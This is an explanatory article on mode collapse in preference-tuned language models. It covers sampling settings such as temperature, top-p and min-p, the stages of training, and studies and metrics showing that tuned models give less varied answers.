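# Mode collapse after preference tuning: why tuned language models vary less, and what sampling temperature can still do

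## How a language model picks its words, and what tuning and sampling settings change

Mode collapse occurs when a language model concentrates its answers on one or a few of the many that would be acceptable. Someone who asks such a model for a short story twenty times may get twenty stories with much the same plot. Assistants usually vary less than the plain text predictors developers built them from. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) lists some of the resulting problems: methods that draw many answers and keep the best have less to choose from, and text on creative or contested subjects grows more alike. Training causes the loss of variety, but users can try to counter it by changing a sampling setting such as temperature. Whether that can work depends on the arithmetic of sampling and on how each stage of training changes the model's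 probabilities.

### From scores to words

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network takes in all the text so far and outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit z and divides by the total:

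pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The token probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding the same number to every logit doesn't change them. A gap of one nat, the unit for these gaps, makes the higher-scoring token about 2.7 times as probable as the lower one, and a gap of four nats makes it about 55 times as probable. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

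The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. Differences in token probabilities therefore compound over the length of an answer. Suppose the most likely token has probability 0.96 at every step of a 20-token answer. The answer made up of those tokens then has probability 0.96²⁰, or about 0.44, so nearly half of all samples will match it word for word. If the most likely token has probability 0.40 at every step, the probability falls to about one in 90 million, and samples will almost never repeat that answer.

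Entropy puts a number on this difference. For a distribution p it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the result is in nats, and e raised to the power H gives an effective number of choices. Six equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.79 nats and, as one would hope, six effective choices.

### Temperature, top-p, top-k and min-p

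Temperature, written T, is a number by which the software divides every logit before applying the softmax:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

This amounts to raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the results sum to one. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) uses this form. T = 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, and no temperature changes the ranking of the tokens. Below 1, the gaps between probabilities widen and entropy falls, until near zero the model always picks the most likely token. Above 1, the gaps shrink and entropy rises towards that of an even spread over the vocabulary.

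Other settings remove tokens altogether. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) argued for this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Its text fell into repetitive loops when they searched for the most probable continuation, and drifted into gibberish when they sampled from the full distribution. They blamed the gibberish on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but together likely enough to derail a passage. They proposed top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities.

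Top-k sampling, which was already in use, keeps a fixed number k of the most probable tokens. Holtzman and colleagues objected that no single k suits every step, because the number of reasonable next words can range from one to hundreds. Min-p, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Turning Up the Heat*, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. The recommended fraction is between 0.05 and 0.1. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) shows that all of these rules have the same form, in which a condition determines an active set of tokens and the next token is sampled from that set.

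Two made-up distributions over six tokens show what the settings do. One is fairly flat, (0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12, 0.05, 0.03), and the other is peaked, (0.96, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005, 0.003, 0.002).

| Setting | Flat distribution | Entropy (nats) | Peaked distribution | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.609, 0.238, 0.086, 0.055, 0.010, 0.003 | 1.08 | 0.9994, 0.0004, 0.0001, rest below 0.0001 | 0.005 |
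| T = 1 | 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12, 0.05, 0.03 | 1.51 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005, 0.003, 0.002 | 0.22 |
| T = 1.5 | 0.320, 0.234, 0.166, 0.143, 0.080, 0.057 | 1.65 | 0.840, 0.064, 0.040, 0.025, 0.018, 0.014 | 0.67 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.435, 0.272, 0.163, 0.130 | 1.28 | 1 | 0 |

At T = 1, the flat distribution has about 4.5 effective choices and the peaked one about 1.2. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increases the peaked distribution's effective choices only to about 2, and its most likely token is still drawn five times in six. The log-probability gap between its top two tokens is 3.9 nats at T = 1. Dividing by 1.5 reduces the gap to 2.6 nats, which is still a ratio of 13 to 1. The corresponding gap in the flat distribution is under half a nat even at T = 1.

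Top-p 0.9 keeps four tokens of the flat distribution, because the first three sum to only 0.80 and the fourth brings the total to 0.92. It keeps only one token of the peaked distribution, which leaves no randomness at that step. Leaving top-p at 0.9 on a model with sharply peaked distributions therefore removes most of the remaining variety. Min-p at 0.1 gives a similar result here, keeping five tokens of the flat distribution (those above 0.04) and one of the peaked (those above 0.096). Top-k with k = 3 keeps three tokens of each, including one with a probability of only 0.01 in the peaked distribution.

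Temperature can also affect how many tokens top-p keeps. If the software applies temperature first, as Nguyen and colleagues describe for min-p, then with T = 1.5, a top-p of 0.9 keeps five tokens of the flat distribution and two of the peaked one.

High temperatures are riskier with a real vocabulary than a six-token example suggests. Nguyen and colleagues give the case of a sentence about rainbows that stops after "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". At T = 1, the model gave "light" a probability of 98.3%. At T = 3, that fell to 34.4%, and the next candidate, "sunlight", got only 8.1%, so more than half of the probability went to words further down the list. Top-p kept many of those words, including "water" and "moisture", while min-p kept only "light" and "sunlight". Raising the temperature makes bad alternatives more likely along with good ones, which is why it causes trouble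 with very peaked distributions.

### The stages of training

A model's logits depend on several rounds of training, which developers usually run in the same order. The first round produces a base model, which learns only to predict the next token of existing text. This training raises the probability the model gives to what people wrote, so where writers differ, a good base model divides probability among several possible next tokens. For Olmo 3, a recent family of models with open weights and data, this round covered about six trillion tokens and was followed by further training on selected text and longer documents.

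Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. It trains the model in the same way, but on example answers to prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern that later developers adapted. The OpenAI team hired 40 contractors, whose example answers made up much of a training set covering about 13,000 prompts. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this set to make the first InstructGPT models. Example answers can also come from other models. Karouzos and colleagues report that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained at this stage on about 2.3 million worked answers from just two "teacher" models.

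Preference tuning then replaces examples with comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see several answers to one prompt and mark which they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements by giving each answer a score. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If one answer scores one point higher, a labeller should prefer it about 73% of the time. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Labellers preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model, which was tuned this way, to those from the original GPT-3, a model of the same size, about 85% of the time.

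Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* and showed that the language model's own probabilities can replace the reward model. For each pair of answers, training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with each measured against its probability under the starting model. The adjustment is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

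Many recent models go through one more stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether a sum is right or a piece of code passes its tests. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applies RLVR after DPO, using mathematics problems and prompts with constraints that software can check. The first pass left the 13-billion-parameter model weaker at mathematics than an earlier development version, so it went through two more passes on mathematics alone. *Olmo 3* (2025) also follows the sequence of SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, which is the usual order but not a necessary one. It
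 includes "RL-Zero" versions that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which makes the Olmo 3 family useful for finding out which stage removes variety.

### The KL penalty

Reinforcement learning on a reward alone has an obvious risk. If one answer scores highest, the best policy is to give that answer every time. RLHF therefore usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model from which preference tuning starts. Rafailov and colleagues write the objective as

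maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x) )

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer written by the model being tuned, r is the reward, π is the tuned model's distribution over answers, and π_ref is the reference model's. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the tuned model's own answers. Tuning maximizes the reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β penalizes moving away from the reference model more heavily. If tuning has made an answer 100 times as probable as it was under the reference model, the objective subtracts about 4.6β from that answer's reward, because the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6.

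Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for including the penalty. It keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and it deters the model from "collapsing to a single mode". *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis, explains the protection against collapse by splitting the penalty into two parts. One rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability, which keeps the output fluent. The other rewards text to which the tuned model itself assigns low probability, which acts as an entropy bonus.

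The people who built RLHF saw the risk of mode collapse early and added a KL penalty to the objective to limit it. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and when β is small, the optimal distribution can still be very concentrated. Some developers now omit the penalty, as in the RLVR stage of Olmo 3, according to Karouzos and colleagues.

### Where the term "mode collapse" comes from

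In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution. The phrase "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older method of producing images. In a GAN, a generator network turns random noise into images, and a competing discriminator network tries to tell them from real ones. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues warned in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) of a "Helvetica scenario", in which the generator turns too many different noise inputs into the same output. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that the later name refers to the generator producing only some of the data's many modes.

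Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common, for example a batch of images that all show the same dog from different angles. He suggested that the cause may be the way the generator and discriminator are trained against each other. The generator can do well by producing whatever the discriminator currently rates most likely to be real. When the discriminator learns to reject that output, the generator switches to another output that the discriminator rates highly.

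Language models have no such opponent during tuning. A GAN that collapses has failed to learn the variety in its data, whereas a language model usually had that variety as a base model and lost it afterwards. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the pseudonymous researcher janus (2022) borrowed the GAN term for "drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns" in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. janus attributed these biases to RLHF, but later issued a correction reporting that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, says that the company had fine-tuned it on highly rated samples. It is therefore safest to use the term to describe outputs without implying a cause. The follow-up post defines mode collapse as a large rise in the model's confidence and a fall in entropy. This is easy to measure but a little too broad,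 since low entropy is desirable when a question has a single right answer.

Mode collapse is a different problem from "model collapse", which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Model collapse happens when each generation of models trains on text that the previous generation wrote. Rare content disappears first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original data. In their main language experiment, they repeatedly fine-tuned a small model on its predecessors' output, and its error on real text grew. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the damage was minor. Mode collapse can result from a single round of tuning on human judgements. The two situations are similar when the example answers for SFT are machine-written, as they were for the reasoning version of Olmo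 3.

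## What has been observed in released models

### The first reports

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by janus, brought the term "mode collapse" to language models. In the post, janus asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?" many times at T = 1 and compared the answers. The model gave nearly the same answer every time, that there was no one answer to this question and individuals had to decide for themselves. It assigned most of the tokens a very high probability, often above 99%. "Are AIs real?" produced almost the same template. An older OpenAI model called davinci, a plain text predictor, gave much more varied answers.

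janus also changed answers partway through and let the model carry on from there. One change inserted a remark about people who mistake shadows for substance. The rest of the answer took account of it, then closed with exactly the same final sentence as before. janus called such endings "attractors" and did not find them in davinci, even at low temperatures.

The best-known example is a request for a random integer between 0 and 100. Here davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. People also choose random numbers unevenly, and a model that predicts human text might reasonably do the same, so janus tried prompts in which a speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. Even then, text-davinci-002 favoured one number, the highest. But when the prompt imitated a Python session, the same model's distribution was fairly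 flat. Collapse was most likely with questions and instructions, the formats its tuning had probably covered.

janus at first blamed RLHF, then published the correction described earlier. OpenAI had in fact left a clue in a blog post, which said that the deployed models used the same human feedback data as its RLHF research but a "similar but slightly different training method". The comparison had a second weakness. text-davinci-002 probably came from a different base model, code-davinci-002, so some of its differences from davinci might have had nothing to do with tuning. This matters less for the number test, since janus found that code-davinci-002 and davinci usually made very similar predictions there.

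In March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* repeated some of the tests and added text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model showed no fixation on 97. Across four prompts, the base model, davinci, did not consistently have higher entropy than the two tuned models. However, two of those prompts imitated a Python session and a Unix command line, which weakens the evidence against mode collapse because janus had already found a Python prompt that avoided the problem. The post also reran a story prompt on which text-davinci-002 had repeatedly made the narrator walk out early. At T = 0.3, davinci had somebody leave in six of ten attempts, so the habit was not unique to the tuned model.

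The pseudonymous essayist gwern objected in a comment that next-token entropy was the wrong measure, because whole texts can lose variety even when each word choice still has several plausible options. gwern cited an anecdote that janus had passed on from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. A team at OpenAI had accidentally trained a model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment, and its stories then ended in a wedding party whatever the prompt. The wording leading up to that ending could still vary a good deal, so entropy at any one token might look normal.

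A handful of prompts can show that collapse exists. One tuned model put much of its probability on a single number when nothing in the request favoured that number. RLHF does not always produce this particular fixation, since text-davinci-003 was trained with RLHF and does not show it. These prompts cannot show how common collapse is, because janus was collecting striking cases. Typical users also see too few answers to notice it. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview of the subject, points out that tuning improves individual answers, while the loss of variety is visible only across many of them.

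### One question, 200 times

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested random choices by sending each prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times at T = 1, with top-p at 1 so that no tokens were excluded. When they asked for a uniform random integer from 1 to 100, the answer was 42 in 78% of calls, and only 15 different numbers ever appeared. A fair generator would produce about 87 different numbers in 200 draws. For an integer from 1 to 10, the answer was 7 in 97% of calls. For a coin flip, it was heads in 85% of calls.

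Ruling out the favourite number did not make the answers much more varied. When told not to pick 42, GPT-4o never did, but it picked 37 in 52% of calls. With 7 ruled out, 71% of the answers were 3.

Jang and colleagues then specified the distribution they wanted in the prompt. When they asked for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. The instruction changed only which single answer the model gave. Another prompt asked for 1 half the time, 5 half the time and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o never gave the forbidden numbers, but it answered 1 every time.

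A model can follow a 70/30 instruction without seeing its other answers, because the sampling software supplies the randomness. The model only has to give A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, which is a gap of 0.85 nats. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 nats, making A about 2.5 million times as probable as B. Without the instruction, the gap was 6.5 nats, so asking for a mixture made the output more lopsided.

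### Describing a distribution without being able to sample from it

Jang and colleagues scored such failures by total variation distance, half the summed absolute difference between two distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. If a model is asked for a 70/30 split and returns 100/0, the distance is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3. The distance is also the share of answers that would have to change to match the target.

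GPT-4o was tested on five target distributions: a fair coin, a 70/30 split, and three distributions over the numbers 1 to 5. Its mean distance from the targets was 0.52, barely better than the 0.54 that a model would get by always giving the most likely option. Seven changes to the prompt, including a report of the model's own past answers and an explicit warning about mode collapse, lowered the mean distance to 0.43 at best.

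One of these prompts told the model to write down a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer, with anything below 0.7 meaning A. It failed on the 70/30 task because the model's numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65. The model converted them correctly, so it answered A every time.

Two other prompts asked for a description of the distribution in a single call, one as a list of 20 example draws and the other as probabilities, from which an ordinary program then drew the answers. Both had a mean distance of about 0.03.

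The lists were not really random either. Across ten separate calls for the same task, the 20 items came in almost the same order, and the coin lists tended to alternate heads and tails. When Jang and colleagues shortened the list to one item, the answers became as concentrated as before. The model can balance each item against earlier ones in the same list, but it can't do this across separate calls.

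They ran the same tests on five other models, all newer than GPT-4o. The last two columns give the mean total variation distance over the five tasks.

| Model | Most frequent number, 1 to 100 | Share of draws | Different numbers in 200 draws | Distance, one answer per call | Distance, list of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
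| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 | 0.47 | under 0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 | 0.39 | 0.00 |

All six models could describe the distributions, but none could sample from them reliably. The extent of the failure varied greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 used more than half of the available numbers. A result from one model therefore does not reliably predict the result from another, even when both come from the same company.

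Success at describing these targets is also less impressive than it looks, because the prompt already contained the distribution and the model had to do little more than copy it. Better tests require the model to infer the distribution from the context or supply it from what it learned in training.

### Probabilities implied by a sentence

In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can work out a distribution. In one example, a boy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to supply the colour of the marble he takes. Red should have a probability of 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. The researchers read the probabilities directly from the model instead of estimating them by counting repeated answers.

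GPT-4o's preference for red could be defended if the task is to guess the colour, since saying red every time gives the most correct guesses. Tuning on human judgements of single answers could easily encourage that behaviour. The same defence doesn't work for some of the other results. When the text mentioned purple marbles first and white ones second, the smaller GPT-4o mini favoured purple for all 100 pairs of numbers that Lovering and colleagues tried, including those with more white marbles than purple, so its choice depended on the wording rather than the numbers.

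They tested twelve models on the marble texts, on short word problems with the same structure, and on requests for a number from a stated range. On the marble texts and the word problems, a crude rule that always assigns a 70% probability to the larger group came closer to the right probabilities than any model did.

Eight open models allowed a comparison of the base and tuned versions. The tuned versions had lower entropy on all three kinds of text, by an average of 0.35 nats for the marbles and 0.82 nats for the number ranges. The comparison is imperfect, because on the marble texts the base models put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours, and the tuned models had an extra instruction to match the numbers. Tuning thus raised the total probability the models put on the possible answers but made them worse at dividing it between those answers.

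### Simulated survey respondents

Some social scientists use language models as stand-ins for people in surveys, a practice known as silicon sampling. They give the model a short description of a person, ask it to answer a survey question as that person, and repeat this for many invented people. They assume that each answer is a random draw from the answers such people would give.

Jang and colleagues tested that assumption on 100 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, each with a five-point answer scale. They wrote 100 personas that specified race, sex, age, education, income and party, and had GPT-4o answer every question once as each persona. The resulting distributions had a mean total variation distance of 0.46 from the real ones. The distance fell to 0.22 when they instead asked GPT-4o to estimate how the public had answered, using one call per question.

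To see why the personas did so badly, the researchers paired each of 20 questions with each of five personas and ran each of the 100 combinations 50 times. The answer never changed in 57 combinations, and in 80 the same answer came back more than 90% of the time.

A real person who answered the same question 50 times would mostly repeat the same opinion, so constancy is not a fault in itself. But a persona with six attributes stands for everyone who shares them, and those people disagree with one another. If the model gives the most typical answer for each group, the disagreement within the group is lost when the answers are combined. Matching the personas to the people who had actually answered each question did not restore it. When Jang and colleagues tried this, the distance was 0.48, which was not significantly different from the first result.

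Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its description was closer to the real answers than the sampled personas were, with a distance of 0.34 against 0.49. But a distance of 0.22 still means that more than a fifth of the answers would have to move to a different option to match the real ones. Jang and colleagues also warn that descriptions may be worse for populations that the training data covers poorly, where there may be no real survey to check them against.

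*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a broader benchmark, found a similar pattern. It tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, against records of people playing economic games and answering personality questionnaires. General-purpose models tended to predict the average response well but underestimate how much people differ. Models with extra training on behavioural data reproduced more of this variation, but were often worse at predicting what a particular person would do.

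### Stories from ten models and from human writers

Concentration is harder to measure in stories than in random numbers or survey scales, which have a short list of possible answers. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) used 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where amateur writers post short stories in response to an opening idea. They kept human stories of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes, and paired only stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that neither was likely to have influenced the other. Ten models each wrote two stories per prompt.

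A story's originality is hard to score consistently, so D K and Hatzel used a simpler judgement. A judge reads a reference story and two others written for the same prompt, then decides which of the two is closer to the reference in theme, events and outcome, ignoring style, names and setting. From many such triplets, they calculated how often a story from the same source as the reference was judged closer to it than a story from a different source. If all the sources were equally varied and had no distinctive patterns, this self-similarity rate would be about 50%.

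The rate was between 80% and 90% for most of the larger models and 73.9% for Kimi K2.5. The lowest rate among the models was 62.6%, for a small Olmo 3 model that had been through SFT but not preference tuning. The rate for human writers was 30.8%, meaning that when the reference was a human story, a model's story was usually closer to it than another human's story was. When the reference was a model's story and the choice was between a human story and a model's, the human story was closer only 9% to 17% of the time.

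Most of these judgements were automatic. GPT-5 summarised each story's theme, events and outcome, and the method chose the story whose summary was closer in meaning to the reference's. D K and Hatzel checked this method against people on 100 triplets. Two human judges agreed with each other 86% of the time, and the automatic method agreed with them 82% of the time. The main effect also appeared in the human judgements. When the reference was by a human, the judges chose a model's story over the second human story 73% of the time, although only 11 triplets were of this kind.

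A plausible explanation for the low human figure is that human stories differ from one another in many directions, while a model's story tends to lie somewhere in the middle, fairly close to each of them. The pattern was strongest among four leading models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5). When the pool included only those models and human writers, and only the automatic judge's most confident decisions were counted, the human self-similarity rate fell to 6.8%. Among the small Olmo models, the rate was 50%, because their stories were altogether unlike the human ones.

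For each prompt, the study compared two stories from the same model with two stories from different people. This is the right comparison for judging what happens when many people use the same model, but it does not show that a model varies less than an individual author, who might also repeat herself when writing two stories from the same idea.

### Similar answers from different companies' models

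Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models largely share the same habits, so using several models is not an easy way to recover variety. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they report on in detail. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Unrelated texts score close to 0 and identical ones score 1.

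When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from a Chinese and an American company. Both used phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

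Jiang and colleagues used T = 1 and a top-p of 0.9, which they describe as allowing a lot of randomness. But when a distribution is sharply peaked, a top-p of 0.9 can remove every alternative, as in the previous section's worked example, so this setting may cause some of the repetition within each model.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reproduced the similarity figure for single models, averaging 0.805 across 15 newer models, but questioned its interpretation. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with the similarity between answers to different requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that, since they share a topic and often a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river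 and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The answers in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so a real effect remained, but it was much smaller than the original comparison had suggested.

Schaeffer and colleagues also rechecked the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had reported that when 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, the answers fell into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues obtained the original answers from 43 models and had another model label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in only 3%, so the answers were even more concentrated on one metaphor than the original description implied. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried on their own set of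 models, which makes it an unusually favourable choice for showing a lack of variety.

Neither group has a human baseline, which is a serious gap for the river metaphor because people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and human writers might also do so very often. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers online but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. The story experiment by D K and Hatzel is stronger on this point because it compared human and machine answers to the same prompts.

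It is unclear why models from competing companies resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data sources and contamination by machine-written text as possible causes, but could not test either without details of how the companies train their models. *Generative AI mode collapse* proposes a more specific route. Text from ChatGPT has spread across the internet, and other developers have used it to build their own models, so even models that never went through RLHF could reproduce its patterns.

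### What outside observation cannot settle

Showing that tuning caused a model's lack of variety requires running the same tests on that model before tuning. This is impossible for the best-known commercial models, because their developers sell access only to the tuned versions. OpenAI did for a time offer code-davinci-002, the base model of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. In March 2023, readers of *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* noted that the company was withdrawing it and that GPT-4's base model would apparently not be available either.

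Jang and colleagues could also compare base and tuned versions only for small open models, with seven or eight billion parameters. In all three families they tested, the tuned version was worse at sampling, although the base versions were not reliable either. Tuning is therefore a likely cause of GPT-4o's poor sampling too, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

Differences between commercial models are just as hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 spread its random numbers far more widely than GPT-4o did, but the two models differ in age and presumably in size, training data and tuning method, any of which might explain the result. OpenAI may also have trained the newer model specifically to stop favoring 42, which would improve its random numbers without making its stories more varied.

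## How variety is measured, and where the measures disagree

Researchers use "diversity" to mean several properties of a model's output. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with a target distribution, janus looked at the probabilities of single tokens, and D K and Hatzel compared whole stories. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so whether tuning reduces diversity depends on the measure.

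### What "diversity" can mean

A measure of variety can track how widely the model spreads its probabilities, how much its answers differ from one another, or how closely those answers match a target, such as the range of opinions in a population. Suppose someone asks for A 70% of the time and B 30%, and the model does the reverse. Its probabilities have the right spread and its answers vary as much as they should, but 40% of the answers would have to change to match the request. A model can also spread its probability over hundreds of wordings of a single opinion. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) therefore separates diversity of form, meaning vocabulary and sentence patterns, from diversity of content.

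Answers can also vary within one prompt or across many. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured both for models that summarise Reddit posts. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Writing Oᵢ for the answers to prompt i and D for any diversity measure, they computed

diversity per prompt = (1/500) Σᵢ D(Oᵢ)

diversity across prompts = D(the first answer from every Oᵢ)

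Among summaries of the same post, the RLHF model's varied much less in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. Across posts, the gap between the models was far smaller, as expected, since summaries of different posts have to differ. A low diversity score across prompts suggests habits that appear whatever the request, like the wedding parties in OpenAI's positive-sentiment experiment.

### Entropy and the branching factor

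Entropy measures the spread of probabilities directly. Dividing the entropy of whole answers by their length and converting the result to an effective number of choices gives the branching factor:

B = exp( H(Y | x) / N )

Here H(Y | x) is the entropy of the model's distribution over answers to prompt x, and N is the length of an answer in tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, explain the formula by treating generation as a branching tree. If every step offered B equally likely tokens, there would be Bᴺ possible answers. The branching factor is the value of B that gives this regular tree the same entropy as the model. They found that the branching factor is two to five times lower in tuned models than in base models.

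Nobody can list every possible answer, so Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor from 50 samples per prompt at T = 1 and a top-p of 0.9. For short answers, they calculated the entropy of the tokens that top-p kept at each step. For long ones, they used the average negative log-probability of the tokens drawn. As the text gets longer, this average converges to the value the entropy calculation would give. With top-p at 0.9, a step where one token has a probability above 90% counts as having only one option.

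The branching factor is calculated from the model's probabilities, so it can't be measured from finished texts alone. It also gives a choice between two synonyms the same weight as a choice between two plots, which was gwern's objection to using token entropy as a test for mode collapse.

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) examines a further difficulty, answer length. A branching factor of 1.5 corresponds to about 3,300 effective answers of 20 tokens, but about 10³⁵ answers of 200 tokens. When lengths vary, the result also depends on how entropy is averaged. Suppose half of a model's answers have 10 tokens with an average entropy of 2 nats per token, and the other half have 90 tokens with 0.5 nats per token. Weighting each answer equally, as the branching factor does, gives about 3.5 choices per token, while weighting each token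 equally gives about 1.9.

Cheng and colleagues propose reporting "canopy entropy", the total entropy of an answer, including the uncertainty about its length. They also found that, with model family, task, prompt and length held constant, the correlation between entropy per token and differences in meaning was nearly three times as strong in tuned models as in base models. A fall in token entropy therefore doesn't imply an equal fall in the range of meanings.

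### Counting different words

Lexical measures can be computed from the texts alone. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the distinct-n score is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. The score is easy to compute but penalises long texts, which keep reusing common words. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) points out that psychologists had the same problem when they used a similar ratio to study children's speech, because the score fell as a child said more.

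Liu and colleagues proposed expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), which replaces the total with the number of different tokens that chance would produce:

EAD = U / ( V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᶜ] )

EAD divides the number of different tokens in a text by the number expected if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. For 10,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,522, the expected number is about 8,500. When Liu and colleagues asked people to rate the variety of ten dialogue systems, EAD matched their ranking better than the uncorrected measure did. The rank correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. The correction is imperfect because real text doesn't use all words equally, and on Twitter data EAD still fell with length.

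Researchers also apply the formula to longer n-grams in different ways. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) raises V to the power n, since that is the number of possible n-grams. Karouzos and colleagues keep V as the vocabulary size for runs of one to five tokens, average the five results and cap the score at 1. If 10,000 three-token runs include 8,000 distinct ones and the vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, the first method gives 0.80 and the second gives 0.94. EAD scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

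No version of EAD accounts for meaning. "The film was dull" and "I found that movie boring" share no words, so they score as highly as two opposed opinions would.

### Comparing meanings

The usual measure of semantic diversity converts each answer into an embedding and averages the distances between all pairs. For K answers with embeddings e₁ to e_K, Karouzos and colleagues compute

D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] · Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

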